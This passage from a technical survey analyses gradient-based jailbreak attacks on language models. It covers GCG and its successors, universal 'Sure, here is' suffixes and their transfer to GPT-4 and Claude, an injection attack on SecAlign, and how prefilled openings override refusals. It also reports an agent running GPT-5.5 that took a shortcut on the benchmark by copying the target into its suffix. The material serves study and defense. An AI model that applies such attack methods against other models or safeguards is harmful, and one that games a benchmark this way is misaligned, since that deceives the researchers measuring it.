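With the same number of tests per step, this change made a large difference. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, produce 100 exact strings, AutoPrompt succeeded with 25% of them and GCG with 88%. Cherepanova and Zou found a similar pattern with harmless targets. AutoPrompt made Llama-2-7B-Chat produce the opening sentence of a Wikipedia article 15% of the time, and GCG did so 40% of the time. Neither group included ARCA in its comparison. Zou and colleagues suggested that a version of ARCA that also lets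 all positions compete might improve on GCG.

### How much does the gradient contribute?

Because GCG computes the exact loss for each candidate it tests, it can work with a poor gradient estimate. To test how poor the estimate is, Ben-Tov and Sharif's *TROPT* ran 14 search methods on four open models, gave each method the same computing budget and ranked them by the lowest loss they reached. GCG's average rank was about 4.5. Two of its variants did better. PAL, which samples candidates slightly differently, averaged about 3, and MAC, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, averaged about 3.5. HotFlip, which relies on the gradient estimate without checking it, did clearly worse than all the others.

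They also ran PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, which made its shortlists random. PAL lost about two ranks, leaving it with an average rank of about 5. A gap of more than 1.48 ranks is significant in their statistical test, so the gradient helps. But PAL with random shortlists still ranked roughly level with the original GCG, which suggests that much of these methods' success comes from testing the candidates exactly.

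*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a way to use this tolerance. A small predictor estimates GCG's gradient from the model's internal state during the forward run, so the backward run is unnecessary. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, because the method still uses the true loss to choose each swap.

### Why the target was "Sure, here is"

The algorithm works with any target string. Zou and colleagues wanted a universal suffix, one that gets a model to comply with many requests it would normally refuse, including requests not used in the search. They saw two problems with using a complete answer as the target. A complete answer fits only one request. Each request also has many acceptable answers, and the one a researcher writes down may be much less likely than others the model could give.

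In Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the target is a short opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. If the request is for a limerick about a cat, the target would be "Sure, here is a limerick about a cat:". The loss ignores everything after this opening, so the model can write any limerick. Because the targets for all requests have the same form, a single suffix may be able to produce all of them.

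What they assumed can be written as a product:

p(opening and answer | request, suffix) = p(opening | request, suffix) × p(answer | request, suffix, opening)

Here "answer" means any continuation that does what the user asked. The search raises only the first factor, and Zou and colleagues expected the second to be high already. Their intuition was that if a suffix switches the model into a "mode" in which agreeing is the most likely reply, the model will probably go on to do what it agreed to. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already used this idea by telling the model to start its response with "Sure".

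Earlier work on models that take both images and text had found that forcing the first token was often sufficient. Zou and colleagues thought that targeting only the first token was too risky with text alone. A suffix such as "forget the request and tell a joke" could make "Sure" likely, and the loss would be low even though the model ignored the request. Repeating the request in the target makes this less likely.

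The assumption doesn't always hold, and Ben-Tov and Sharif call the standard opening a bottleneck. The assumption is also harder to extend to personas, because a character's opening words determine much less about the rest of the response. When a model has learned to refuse a request, the main question is whether it will agree or decline, and the opening largely determines the answer.

The suffixes were mostly unreadable, but part of one read like an instruction to repeat the first sentence starting with "Sure", which is close to what the loss rewarded. The search had started from arbitrary tokens and had no built-in preference for readable text. In that case, at least, it seems to have found a request for the opening rather than an obscure flaw in the model.

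### One suffix for many requests

To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues gave each training request its own target opening and added up the losses. A harmless version would look for one suffix that makes a model begin with "Once upon a" whether the user asks about France or about boiling an egg. The algorithm changes in three ways:

- It adds up the gradients from all current requests before drawing up the shortlists. It first limits the size of each gradient so that no single request dominates.
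- It tests each candidate suffix on all current requests and keeps the one with the lowest total loss.
- It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than using all the requests from the start.

The same sums can include several models, as long as they share a tokenizer. Each extra request adds computation. With 25 requests, testing one suffix exactly requires evaluating 25 prompts, so a full run could take up to 6.4 million evaluations.

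### Success rates in 2023

Zou and colleagues measured two kinds of success. For exact strings, the optimized tokens made up the whole user message, and the model had to output the target word for word. The targets were harmful texts averaging 16 tokens. For behaviors, the optimized tokens followed a harmful request, and an attempt counted if the model made a reasonable effort to comply, whatever words it used. The table shows success rates on two open chat models for four search methods, including PEZ, which keeps an unrounded copy of the prompt. The last column is for a single suffix optimized on 25 requests and tested on 100 new ones.

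| Model | Method | Exact strings | Behaviors, one suffix each | Behaviors, universal suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88 | 99 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57 | 56 | 84 |

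On Vicuna, GCG is much better than AutoPrompt at producing exact strings but only slightly better at producing behaviors. When the model complies with a request, it can choose its own words after the opening, so a less precise search can be enough. A high behavior rate is therefore poor evidence that a method can force an arbitrary string. The behavior rates also combine both factors in the product above, so they don't show how often the opening appeared without the answer.

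On Llama 2, the universal suffix worked on 84% of requests that weren't used to find it, while suffixes fitted to individual requests worked on only 56%. This is odd if fitting one request is the easier task. It may be because the universal search adds a new request only after the suffix has succeeded on the earlier ones, which would rule out suffixes that achieve a low loss but don't work. The search on a single request has no such check.

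Zou and colleagues then took suffixes they had optimized on versions of Vicuna and a similar open model, Guanaco, and tried them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. They counted a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, compared with 1.8%, 8.0% and zero without a suffix. The rate for GPT-3.5 may be high partly because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's answers, which could make the two models vulnerable to the same suffixes.

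More optimization didn't always improve this transfer. In a run on four open models, the success rate on commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even though the loss on the open models was still decreasing slowly. Zou and colleagues thought the suffix was overfitting to the models used in the search.

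## How reliably can current methods force an arbitrary string?

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) forced 88% of Zou and colleagues' exact strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Those strings were ordinary text, in which a model can often guess the next words from the first few, so the search mainly has to force the words the model wouldn't have guessed. Random tokens can't be guessed this way. In the hardest published test, which used ten random tokens as the target, the strongest earlier method left the string with a probability below one in 10¹⁶ on a common open model. The best newer method reached about 7% on strings it hadn't been developed on, though single tokens are much easier to force.

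### Reaching a single token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrowed the idea of reachability from control theory, the study of how to steer a system through its inputs. An output is reachable from a fixed piece of text if some prompt placed before the text makes the model produce that output under greedy decoding. They tested one-token outputs. They first looked for prompts of one to three tokens with a simple greedy search of their own. If that failed, they ran GCG with 4, 6, 8 and finally 10 tokens.

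On 5,000 Wikipedia passages, the searches forced the actual next token over 97% of the time on each of three models. For 25 passages, the researchers also targeted each of the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely, and forced over 85% of them. When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, the success rate on Falcon-7B fell to 46%. These figures are lower bounds, because a search can miss a prompt that would work.

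Of these figures, the 46% is the closest to a rate for arbitrary tokens. In that test, unlikely tokens that the search reached needed about as many prompt tokens as likely ones. In some cases, four or fewer prompt tokens turned one of the least likely outputs into the most likely. A low starting probability is therefore poor evidence that a model can't be made to produce a token.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit in the other direction, for a single self-attention layer, the part of a model in which tokens exchange information. They split the layer's output into a part that comes from the fixed text and a part that comes from the prompt. To produce a desired output exactly, the prompt's part must cancel whatever in the text's part points away from it. With k prompt tokens, the output is unreachable if:

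size of the unwanted part > k × γ

Here γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest vector the prompt may contain. A longer prompt can cancel more. But a real model has many layers, and a token only has to rank first to be produced, so the theorem doesn't identify any string that a real model can't produce.

Counting prompts gives a cruder limit for whole strings. Greedy decoding yields one output per prompt, so if the vocabulary has V tokens and the rest of the input is fixed, prompts of k tokens can produce at most Vᵏ different outputs. There are Vⁿ strings of n tokens, so nine-token prompts can produce at most one in V of all ten-token strings. This limit does not apply when the prompt is longer than the target, though a search still has to find a prompt that works.

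### What GCG's successors change

Most successors keep the token-forcing loss and change one part of the search. GBDA, PEZ, projected gradient descent (PGD) and ADC search among continuous values instead of swapping tokens. In PGD, each position holds a blend of tokens, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. After each gradient step, the program moves the weights to the nearest values that meet these conditions. Replacing each blend with a single token at the end is difficult, because a mixture of 60% "cat" and 40% "dog" can have a low loss even if neither word does.

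ADC (adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimization) narrows the blends gradually. According to *Claudini* (2026), a comparison of search methods, ADC keeps a running average, w, of how many target tokens the model gets wrong, and lets each position blend about 2ʷ tokens. The limit is 1,024 tokens when ten are wrong, 8 when three are wrong, and 1 when none are wrong. Because the blends narrow as the search nears its goal, little is lost in the final conversion.

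Other methods keep GCG's swaps but rank the candidates differently. GCG estimates a swap's effect by multiplying how well it lines up with the gradient by how far it moves the embedding, so a long move in a mediocre direction can outrank a shorter one in a better direction. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) first keeps the swaps whose direction best matches the one the gradient recommends, measured by cosine similarity, then samples from these at random, favoring those with a larger predicted fall in the loss.

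The earlier example with replacement tokens A, B and C shows the difference. The current token was at (1, 0), the gradient was (2, −1) and the loss was 5.0.

| Swap to | Distance moved | Predicted fall in loss | Cosine | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.41 | 3 | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| B | 2.00 | 4 | 0.89 | 5.5 |
| C | 1.00 | 1 | 0.45 | 4.7 |

GCG's estimate ranks B first, although B increases the loss. The cosine ranks A first, and A is the best swap. But if the filter kept two tokens, B would be one of them and would be more likely than A to be drawn at random. The method therefore depends on a strict filter and still needs the exact test.

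MAC changes the gradient itself by averaging it over time, a technique called momentum. At step t it uses:

mₜ = μ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ) gₜ

With μ at 0.4, the current gradient has a weight of 0.6, the previous one 0.24 and the one before that about 0.1. A token that looks promising for several steps in a row then ranks above one that looks promising only once.

Two methods reduce the computation in each step. Probe sampling uses a small model to score all the candidates and runs the large model only on the best of them. It decides how many to pass on by comparing the two models' rankings on a small sample. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* replaces the backward run with a gradient predictor. In tests on harmful requests, this method completed 1.5 to 3 times as many searches per second as GCG. Its success rates were similar to GCG's, for example 50.9% against 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B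 and 19.4% against 17.2% on Llama-2-7B. Users have to train a new predictor for each model and type of target.

The optimized tokens also don't have to come last. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) ran GCG on 100 harmful requests with the tokens either before or after the request. Neither position was consistently better across the five models. Placing the tokens first raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 45% to 60%, but lowered it on Mistral-7B from 94% to 71%. On Vicuna-7B, tokens optimized for the start of the prompt succeeded on 83% of requests when placed there, and on 99% when the researchers tried both positions and counted a success in either, though part of that gain comes from having a second try.

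### Prompts that people can read

None of these changes makes the prompt readable. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added that goal to GCG. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximizes:

score = f(prompt) − λ × average of −ln p(each prompt token | the tokens before it)

Here f measures the effect the researcher wants, such as the model's preference for a certain next word. The second term penalizes prompts that are improbable under a language model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Because the best λ is hard to know in advance, EPO uses eight values and keeps one prompt for each. At every step it makes 32 altered copies of each prompt and pools all 256. For each λ, it then keeps the prompt in the pool that scores highest under that λ. With a single prompt and λ at zero, EPO becomes GCG.

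The search produces prompts that range from more readable to more effective. These are three of the prompts it found for making Pythia-12B continue with "dog". Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and ordinary 12-token passages from a large text collection have a perplexity of around 40.

| Prompt | Perplexity | Probability of "dog" relative to its nearest rival |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 91 | 2.6 times |
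| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 208 | 26 times |
| canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The | 6,718 | 97 times |

The most readable of the three makes "dog" the greedy output, but a sampled reply would contain "dog" less reliably than with the other two. Low perplexity isn't always a sign of good writing, and *ContextBench* (2025) warns that very low values can come from simple repetition.

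EPO often gets stuck. When Thompson and colleagues used it to activate one neuron as strongly as possible, the best activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 random starts. Swapping single tokens makes fluent text especially hard to produce, because a word made of two tokens becomes nonsense if the search replaces only one of them. ContextBench adds two remedies: a language model periodically writes variations on the current prompts, or the program freezes the tokens that matter most and a second model rewrites the text around them.

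Making a model say "dog" is a much easier task than forcing a string, and Thompson and colleagues didn't use EPO for whole strings.

### Ten random tokens

Claudini provides the hardest test. Each target is 10 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, so a method can't exploit the string's meaning or the model's tendency to continue "Sure" with a compliant answer. The search must force the target with a 15-token suffix, which is the model's only input apart from the chat template. Each search gets 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, about a third of Ben-Tov and Sharif's estimate for a standard GCG run.

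The researchers ran 33 earlier methods after removing the parts specific to jailbreaks. To improve on these methods, they tuned 25 of them with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings automatically, using 100 trials for each method. They also had AI agents write new search algorithms. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had the code and results of all 33 methods and went through 100 rounds of designing, testing and revising an algorithm.

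The reported losses are almost certainly averages per token, not totals for the ten-token string. The paper defines the loss as a sum, but its detailed descriptions of the algorithms divide by the number of target tokens, and the size of the numbers supports this. Qwen-2.5-7B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. If it gave all of them the same probability, the loss would be ln 150,000, or about 11.9, for each token and 119 for the string. Several of the weakest methods have losses near 12 on Qwen, and the worst reaches 18. If these were totals, even the worst method would have given each random token a typical probability of 16%. It is more plausible that they are averages and the weak methods did no better than chance.

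The probability of the whole string is then e^(−10 × loss). For a loss of 3.78, that is e^(−37.8), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The table converts the training losses on Qwen to probabilities. These losses are averages over the five random targets used to develop and tune the methods.

| Method | Loss per token | Typical probability per token | Probability of the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method, default settings | 3.78 | 2.3% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
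| The same method, tuned | 1.70 | 18% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Best method designed by GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 15% | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Best method designed by GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 35% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Best method designed by Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 76% | 6% |
| Best method designed by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 89% | 30% |

The tuned method lowered the loss from 3.78 to 1.70, but a sampled reply would still contain the string only about once in 24 million attempts. The GPT-5.5 row excludes a version that copied the target. Tuning a close variant of the strongest earlier method gave a loss of 1.41 in its best trial, somewhat better than 1.70.

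The 30% in the last row describes a typical target rather than an average success rate. Claude's losses had a standard deviation of 0.2, larger than their mean, so they must have varied a lot between targets. For example, four targets with a loss of 0.02 and one with 0.52 would produce that mean and standard deviation. Sampling would then produce each of the first four strings 82% of the time and the fifth about once in 180 attempts.

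The benchmark reports losses but not how often the target strings appeared. Greedy decoding is guaranteed to produce a string whose total probability is above one half, which for ten tokens means an average loss below 0.069 per token. Above that loss, a single target token can be less likely than an alternative, and the model then produces a different string. The mellowmax objective therefore gives extra weight to the target tokens with the highest loss. In a test reported with *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, researchers tried to force 80 strings from four starting points each, with at most 50 steps per search. Plain GCG succeeded in fewer than one in eight searches, and GCG with mellowmax in more than one in five. The competition's organizers had trained the models to resist searches that use the ordinary loss, which may have given any unusual objective an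 advantage.

### Results on other models

Claudini also tested the methods on new random strings and on five models. Nobody used Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3-8B to develop the new algorithms. The table shows the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Search method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B (unseen) | Llama-3-8B (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 13.87 | 6.47 | 6.66 |
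| ARCA | 12.26 | 9.51 | 3.75 | 1.28 | 8.72 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 |
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 |
| Probe sampling | 6.68 | 4.12 | 4.82 | 1.92 | 2.96 |
| MAC | 6.18 | 3.42 | 4.54 | 1.94 | 3.17 |
| TAO | 5.16 | 3.84 | 2.93 | 1.51 | 2.88 |
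| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 |
| Claude's best method | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 |

A method that nearly solves the task on one model can fail on another. On Qwen, Claude's best method gave new strings a typical probability of about 7%. On Llama-2, it did worse than plain GCG, even though Claude had used 44 of its 100 rounds on that model. Tuned GCG got the best result on Llama-2, a loss of 3.05, which means a string probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. On Gemma-2-2B, ADC with its default settings beat every other method.

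TAO, MAC and probe sampling did better than GCG on average across the five models, while PGD and ADC roughly matched it. These rankings apply to random strings under one computing budget. The researchers removed features that some methods rely on, and Claudini cautions that a low rank here doesn't make a method weak at its original task. The comparison between Claude and Optuna is also uneven, because Optuna tuned the methods only on Qwen while Claude worked on three models.

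Claude's best method combines ADC with LSGM, a technique from the strongest earlier method. Each layer of a language model adds the result of its computation to a copy of its input. LSGM scales down the part of the gradient that passes through the computation, which gives more weight to the part that passes through the copy. The Kimi agent independently found the same combination. Much of the remaining gain came from adjusting settings, and Claude tried 46 variants of its best design that differed only in their settings. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best training loss on Qwen was 2.12 instead of 0.12. The agents' advantage therefore came mostly from recombining and tuning published methods.

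### Copying the target

The task has a much easier solution, because a 15-token suffix can contain the whole 10-token target and still have five tokens left for an instruction to repeat it. The researchers knew this when they set the lengths, but only one agent, running GPT-5.5, used it. Within eight attempts, it noticed that it could start the search from a suffix that already included the target. The resulting loss was 0.09 on the training strings and 0.04 on new ones, which gives a new string a probability of about 67%. No search without this shortcut did as well on new strings. The researchers wanted better search algorithms, so they told the agent to stop using the shortcut and excluded the shortcut from the main comparison.

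The shortcut shows that Qwen could produce these strings all along, so when the earlier methods left a string with a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, they had failed to find a good prompt. One likely reason is that they change only one or a few tokens at a time. A target token in the suffix and a cue to repeat it may each help little without the other. A one-word target avoids this problem because a single swap puts the whole word into the prompt. Thompson and colleagues found that EPO's prompts often just repeated the target word several times, so they barred the word and its variants from the prompt, as Jones and colleagues had done with the senators' names.

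Even a perfect success rate may show only that the model can repeat text, unless the search is barred from putting the target's words in the suffix. With that ban, a test measures whether the model can produce the string without copying it. If a search makes a model say "I am a sailor", one should therefore check whether the suffix contains those words.

### When the gradient barely helps

In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) measured how much the gradient helps in an attack on SecAlign, a defense that fine-tunes models to ignore instructions hidden in the data they process. For each of 50 tasks, they inserted an instruction to print "Hacked" into the data and searched for 20 more tokens that would make the model obey. They compared ordinary GCG, which uses the gradient to choose candidate token swaps, with a version that chose them at random. Both versions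 kept the swap with the lowest exact loss, started from the same tokens, and ran for 500 steps, testing 512 swaps per step.

On average, the two versions did about equally well. When the researchers averaged over the largest number of runs, the gradient lowered the best loss by 0.2, with a standard deviation of 2.5 across the tasks. With 50 tasks, the true average could lie anywhere from a benefit of about 0.9 to a harm of about 0.5. A benefit of 0.9 would make the target 2.5 times as likely, so the experiment rules out a large advantage but not a modest one. The starting tokens and luck mattered more than the gradient. In single runs, one version sometimes did much better than the other, but these differences shrank as the researchers averaged over more runs.

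The result probably doesn't extend to arbitrary strings, because the target was a single word that the injected instruction already named. The model's training against injected instructions may also have made the gradient less informative. On four open models, Ben-Tov and Sharif did find a significant benefit from the gradient.

The gradient seems to help more when the target is a random string. Claudini includes PRS, a random search without gradients, whose average loss over the five models was 12.33, compared with 4.43 for GCG. On Qwen, PRS did no better than giving every token the same probability. PRS also differs from GCG in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison like Pandya and colleagues'. But all five gradient-free methods in the benchmark did far worse than GCG, which suggests that the gradient matters most when the target is long and nothing in the prompt already makes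 it likely.

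## Does the rest of the reply follow from a forced opening?

The rest of the reply often doesn't follow from a forced opening. A model can write the forced words and then retract them, change the subject or stop. The token-forcing loss doesn't measure this, because it scores only the opening.

The probability of an opening is the total probability of all the replies that begin with it, a sum that *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) calls a prefix probability. For a chat model with a suffix in its prompt:

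p(opening | prompt, suffix) = Σ p(opening followed by c | prompt, suffix)

The sum runs over every possible continuation c, including those that stay in character and those that take everything back.

Suppose a user asks about a tax form, and a search has found a suffix that makes the model begin "Ahoy, I am a sailor" with probability 0.95. Suppose also that the model stays in character in only 10% of the replies that begin this way.

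| What the model writes | Share of replies with the opening | Share of all replies |
|---|---|---|
| The opening, then an answer in a sailor's voice | 10% | 9.5% |
| The opening, then a correction and an ordinary answer | 70% | 66.5% |
| The opening and nothing else | 20% | 19% |
| Some other opening | | 5% |

The loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, and it would be the same however the model divided the 95% among the first three rows. More searching could at best make the opening certain, which would raise the sailor's share from 9.5% to 10%.

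The search can also select the suffix that produces fewer in-character replies. A second suffix might produce the opening only 60% of the time but keep the model in character in 80% of those replies. The model would then reply as a sailor 48% of the time, five times as often as with the first suffix. But the second suffix's loss is 0.51, higher than the first's, so the search would discard it.

### What came after "Sure, here is"

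Zou and colleagues had assumed that a model would usually fulfill a request once it had agreed to it. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AdvPrefix* by examining what models wrote after the standard opening. They ran GCG on 50 harmful requests and four chat models from 2023 and 2024, then labelled the 800 resulting replies by hand. A reply succeeded only if it agreed to the request, completed it, and stayed on topic with realistic detail. About 90% of each model's replies failed.

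Some of these failures were direct refusals. Others were incomplete, because the model wrote the opening and then either stopped or added a disclaimer that it couldn't help. The rest were unfaithful, meaning the model fully answered a different request. In one case, it took "plant" in the gardening sense and gave advice on choosing and watering seeds.

The mix varied greatly between models. The table shows results from the main experiments, which used a 20-token suffix and a language model as the judge. The last column is calculated from the others.

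| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful | Success among replies that weren't direct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13% | 72% | 0% | 15% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13% | 46% | 22% | 20% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 48% | 17% | 18% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 4% | 17% | 68% | 12% |

Llama-2 and Gemma-2 have similar success rates for different reasons. Llama-2 usually refused from the start, so the search rarely got it to agree. Gemma-2 almost never refused outright, but it rarely gave an answer after agreeing.

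A better search should therefore help on Llama-2 but not on Gemma-2, and the results fit this. Lengthening the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens generally lowered the loss. Success doubled to 26% on Llama-2 but fell from 11% to 10% on Gemma-2. The hand-labelled replies show the same pattern across all four models. Attacks with a lower loss led to fewer direct refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful replies, and the failure rate stayed above 80%.

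### Writing the opening in by hand

The problem in these results was the target, so no improvement to the search algorithm could fix it, even one that lowered the loss further. Zhu and colleagues tested this by prefilling the reply with "Sure, here is" and the request, which makes the opening certain, as a search with a loss of zero would. Direct refusals disappeared, but incomplete and unfaithful replies remained common, and the success rate was not significantly higher than with the optimized suffixes.

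A researcher can run the same test before starting a search. In the sailor example, they would begin 100 replies with "Ahoy, I am a sailor", let the model finish them and count how many stay in character. If only 10 do, a suffix that only forces the opening can't be expected to keep the model in character much more than 10% of the time. This limit doesn't apply to suffixes that also change how the model continues, and there is evidence that some optimized suffixes do.

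The wording of the opening matters a lot. Changing it raised GCG's success on Llama-3 from 16% to 70% when the search optimized a 40-token suffix, and from 14% to 80% (the figures in the paper's abstract) when it optimized the entire 40-token prompt. Forcing an opening can therefore work well when the model tends to complete the reply that the opening begins. The REINFORCE objective is an alternative that scores whole sampled replies instead of a fixed string.

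An opening can be easier to force without making the attack much more successful. Llama-3 seldom begins a reply with "Sure" but often begins with "Here". When Zhu and colleagues shortened the target from "Sure, here is" to "Here is", the loss fell consistently, but the attack succeeded only slightly more often, if at all.

### Automated judges missed the failures

Researchers usually rely on a language model to judge whether an attack worked. Zhu and colleagues compared three widely used judges with their own hand labels and found that all three overestimated the success rate, especially on the newer models. On Gemma-2, about 10% of attacks worked, but the judges' estimates reached nearly 40%.

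The judges never labeled a direct refusal as a success. They erred on incomplete and unfaithful replies, which begin by agreeing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these judges suited older models, whose replies were mostly either refusals or real answers. HarmBench's judge matched the hand labels on 93.5% of replies from Llama-2 but only 76% of those from Gemma-2. StrongREJECT, the most accurate of the three judges, matched them on 82.5% of Gemma-2's replies.

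Older success rates are therefore hard to compare with these. Zou and colleagues reported 56% on Llama-2 for suffixes fitted to single requests, against 13% here. Judging errors probably explain little of that gap, because the judges did well on Llama-2. Zhu and colleagues used especially harmful requests and a stricter definition of success, either of which could have lowered the rate.

A judge of personas could make a similar mistake if it counts every reply containing "I am a sailor" as adopting the persona, because a reply may go on to retract those words.

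### When the first tokens decide the rest

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, also used prefilling but found that the first few tokens strongly affected what followed. They took 330 harmful requests, generated a harmful answer to each with a jailbroken model, and wrote the first tokens of that answer into Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply. Without these tokens, the model almost never complied. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the replies harmful, first for the original model and then for a version with extra training.

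| Tokens written in | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 3% |
| 10 | 52% | 3% |
| 20 | 56% | 3% |
| 40 | 57% | 5% |

Most of the effect came from the first five tokens. The next 35 added only 15 points, and even then the model stopped following the opening in more than two fifths of cases.

Forced openings could also reduce harmful answers. The base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who write those words rarely go on to comply, and the models had learned this pattern in pretraining.

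Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had mostly taught the chat models to start with a refusal. In an extreme case, training could reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leave the rest of the answer certain once that token appeared. The whole answer would then have a probability of zero, so the model would look perfectly safe until someone supplied the token. When the researchers compared the predictions of chat models and their base versions at each token of harmful answers, they found that the predictions differed mainly at the first few tokens.

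Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback only on replies it generates itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a reply that needs correcting.

Recovery training supplies the missing examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, and half the time they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The model learned to break off partway through a harmful answer, and its performance on ordinary requests barely changed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from a different training method, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times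 as strongly as standard preference training did.

### Why the two studies differ

Qi and colleagues forced the beginning of an answer written for the request. Zhu and colleagues forced an opening that only promised an answer, so the model could still stop or change the subject without contradicting anything it had said. The models also differed. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the newer ones to avoid the familiar "Sure, here is" or to correct themselves after writing it. The two teams also used different requests and standards of success, so no single difference explains the gap between their results.

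Comparisons within each study are more informative. On Llama-3, changing only the target openings raised success from 16% to 70%. On Llama-2, the same forced tokens led to harmful answers 57% of the time before recovery training and 5% after it. The wording of the opening and the model's training can therefore each determine whether the reply follows through.

A short opening can improve a model's accuracy on mathematics problems even if it contains no mathematics and no instruction to reason. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested base models, which have had no chat training. They began Olmo-3-7B's replies with two tokens, a period with a blank line and then the word "Okay". Its accuracy on a standard set of problems rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained by reinforcement learning.

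In data from a late stage of Olmo's training, 83% of the synthetic step-by-step reasoning examples began with "Okay". To test whether this was why the opening worked, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and retrained the model. Starting a reply with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. So the opening worked because of what usually followed it in training, regardless of the word's meaning.

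Such associations can be very specific. On unsafe requests, Olmo gave harmful responses 42.4% of the time when its reply began with "Okay" and a comma, but only 0.2% of the time when a period and a blank line came before "Okay". Position also mattered. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of a solution raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it in any of the next four paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%, apparently because the earlier text had already determined how the solution would continue. The effect also depends on the model, and the researchers found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B.

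By the same reasoning, "Once upon a" should lead a model to continue with a story at some length, because nearly all text that begins that way is a story. "I am a sailor" should do less to determine what follows, because it can begin a memoir, a joke or a line in a language textbook. In a chat model, training to answer as the assistant also works against it.

### Models that reason before they answer

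Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. An attacker or researcher can then force the opening of the reasoning or the opening of the answer. The second is harder to do with a suffix, because the model may reason in many different ways before it reaches the answer:

p(answer's opening | prompt, suffix) = Σ p(r | prompt, suffix) × p(answer's opening | prompt, suffix, r)

The sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning r. No program can list them all, so a search has to estimate the sum from samples, use a single piece of reasoning, or skip the reasoning.

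No published experiment appears to let a model reason freely and then force the opening of its answer. The closest evidence suggests that the reasoning would also strongly influence the rest of the answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, sampling five chains of reasoning per request and five answers per chain. Answers that shared the same reasoning nearly always agreed on whether to comply. For GPT-OSS-20B, the compliance scores of such answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, had an average standard deviation of only 0.003. But the models wrote their own openings, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an opening contradicted the reasoning before it.

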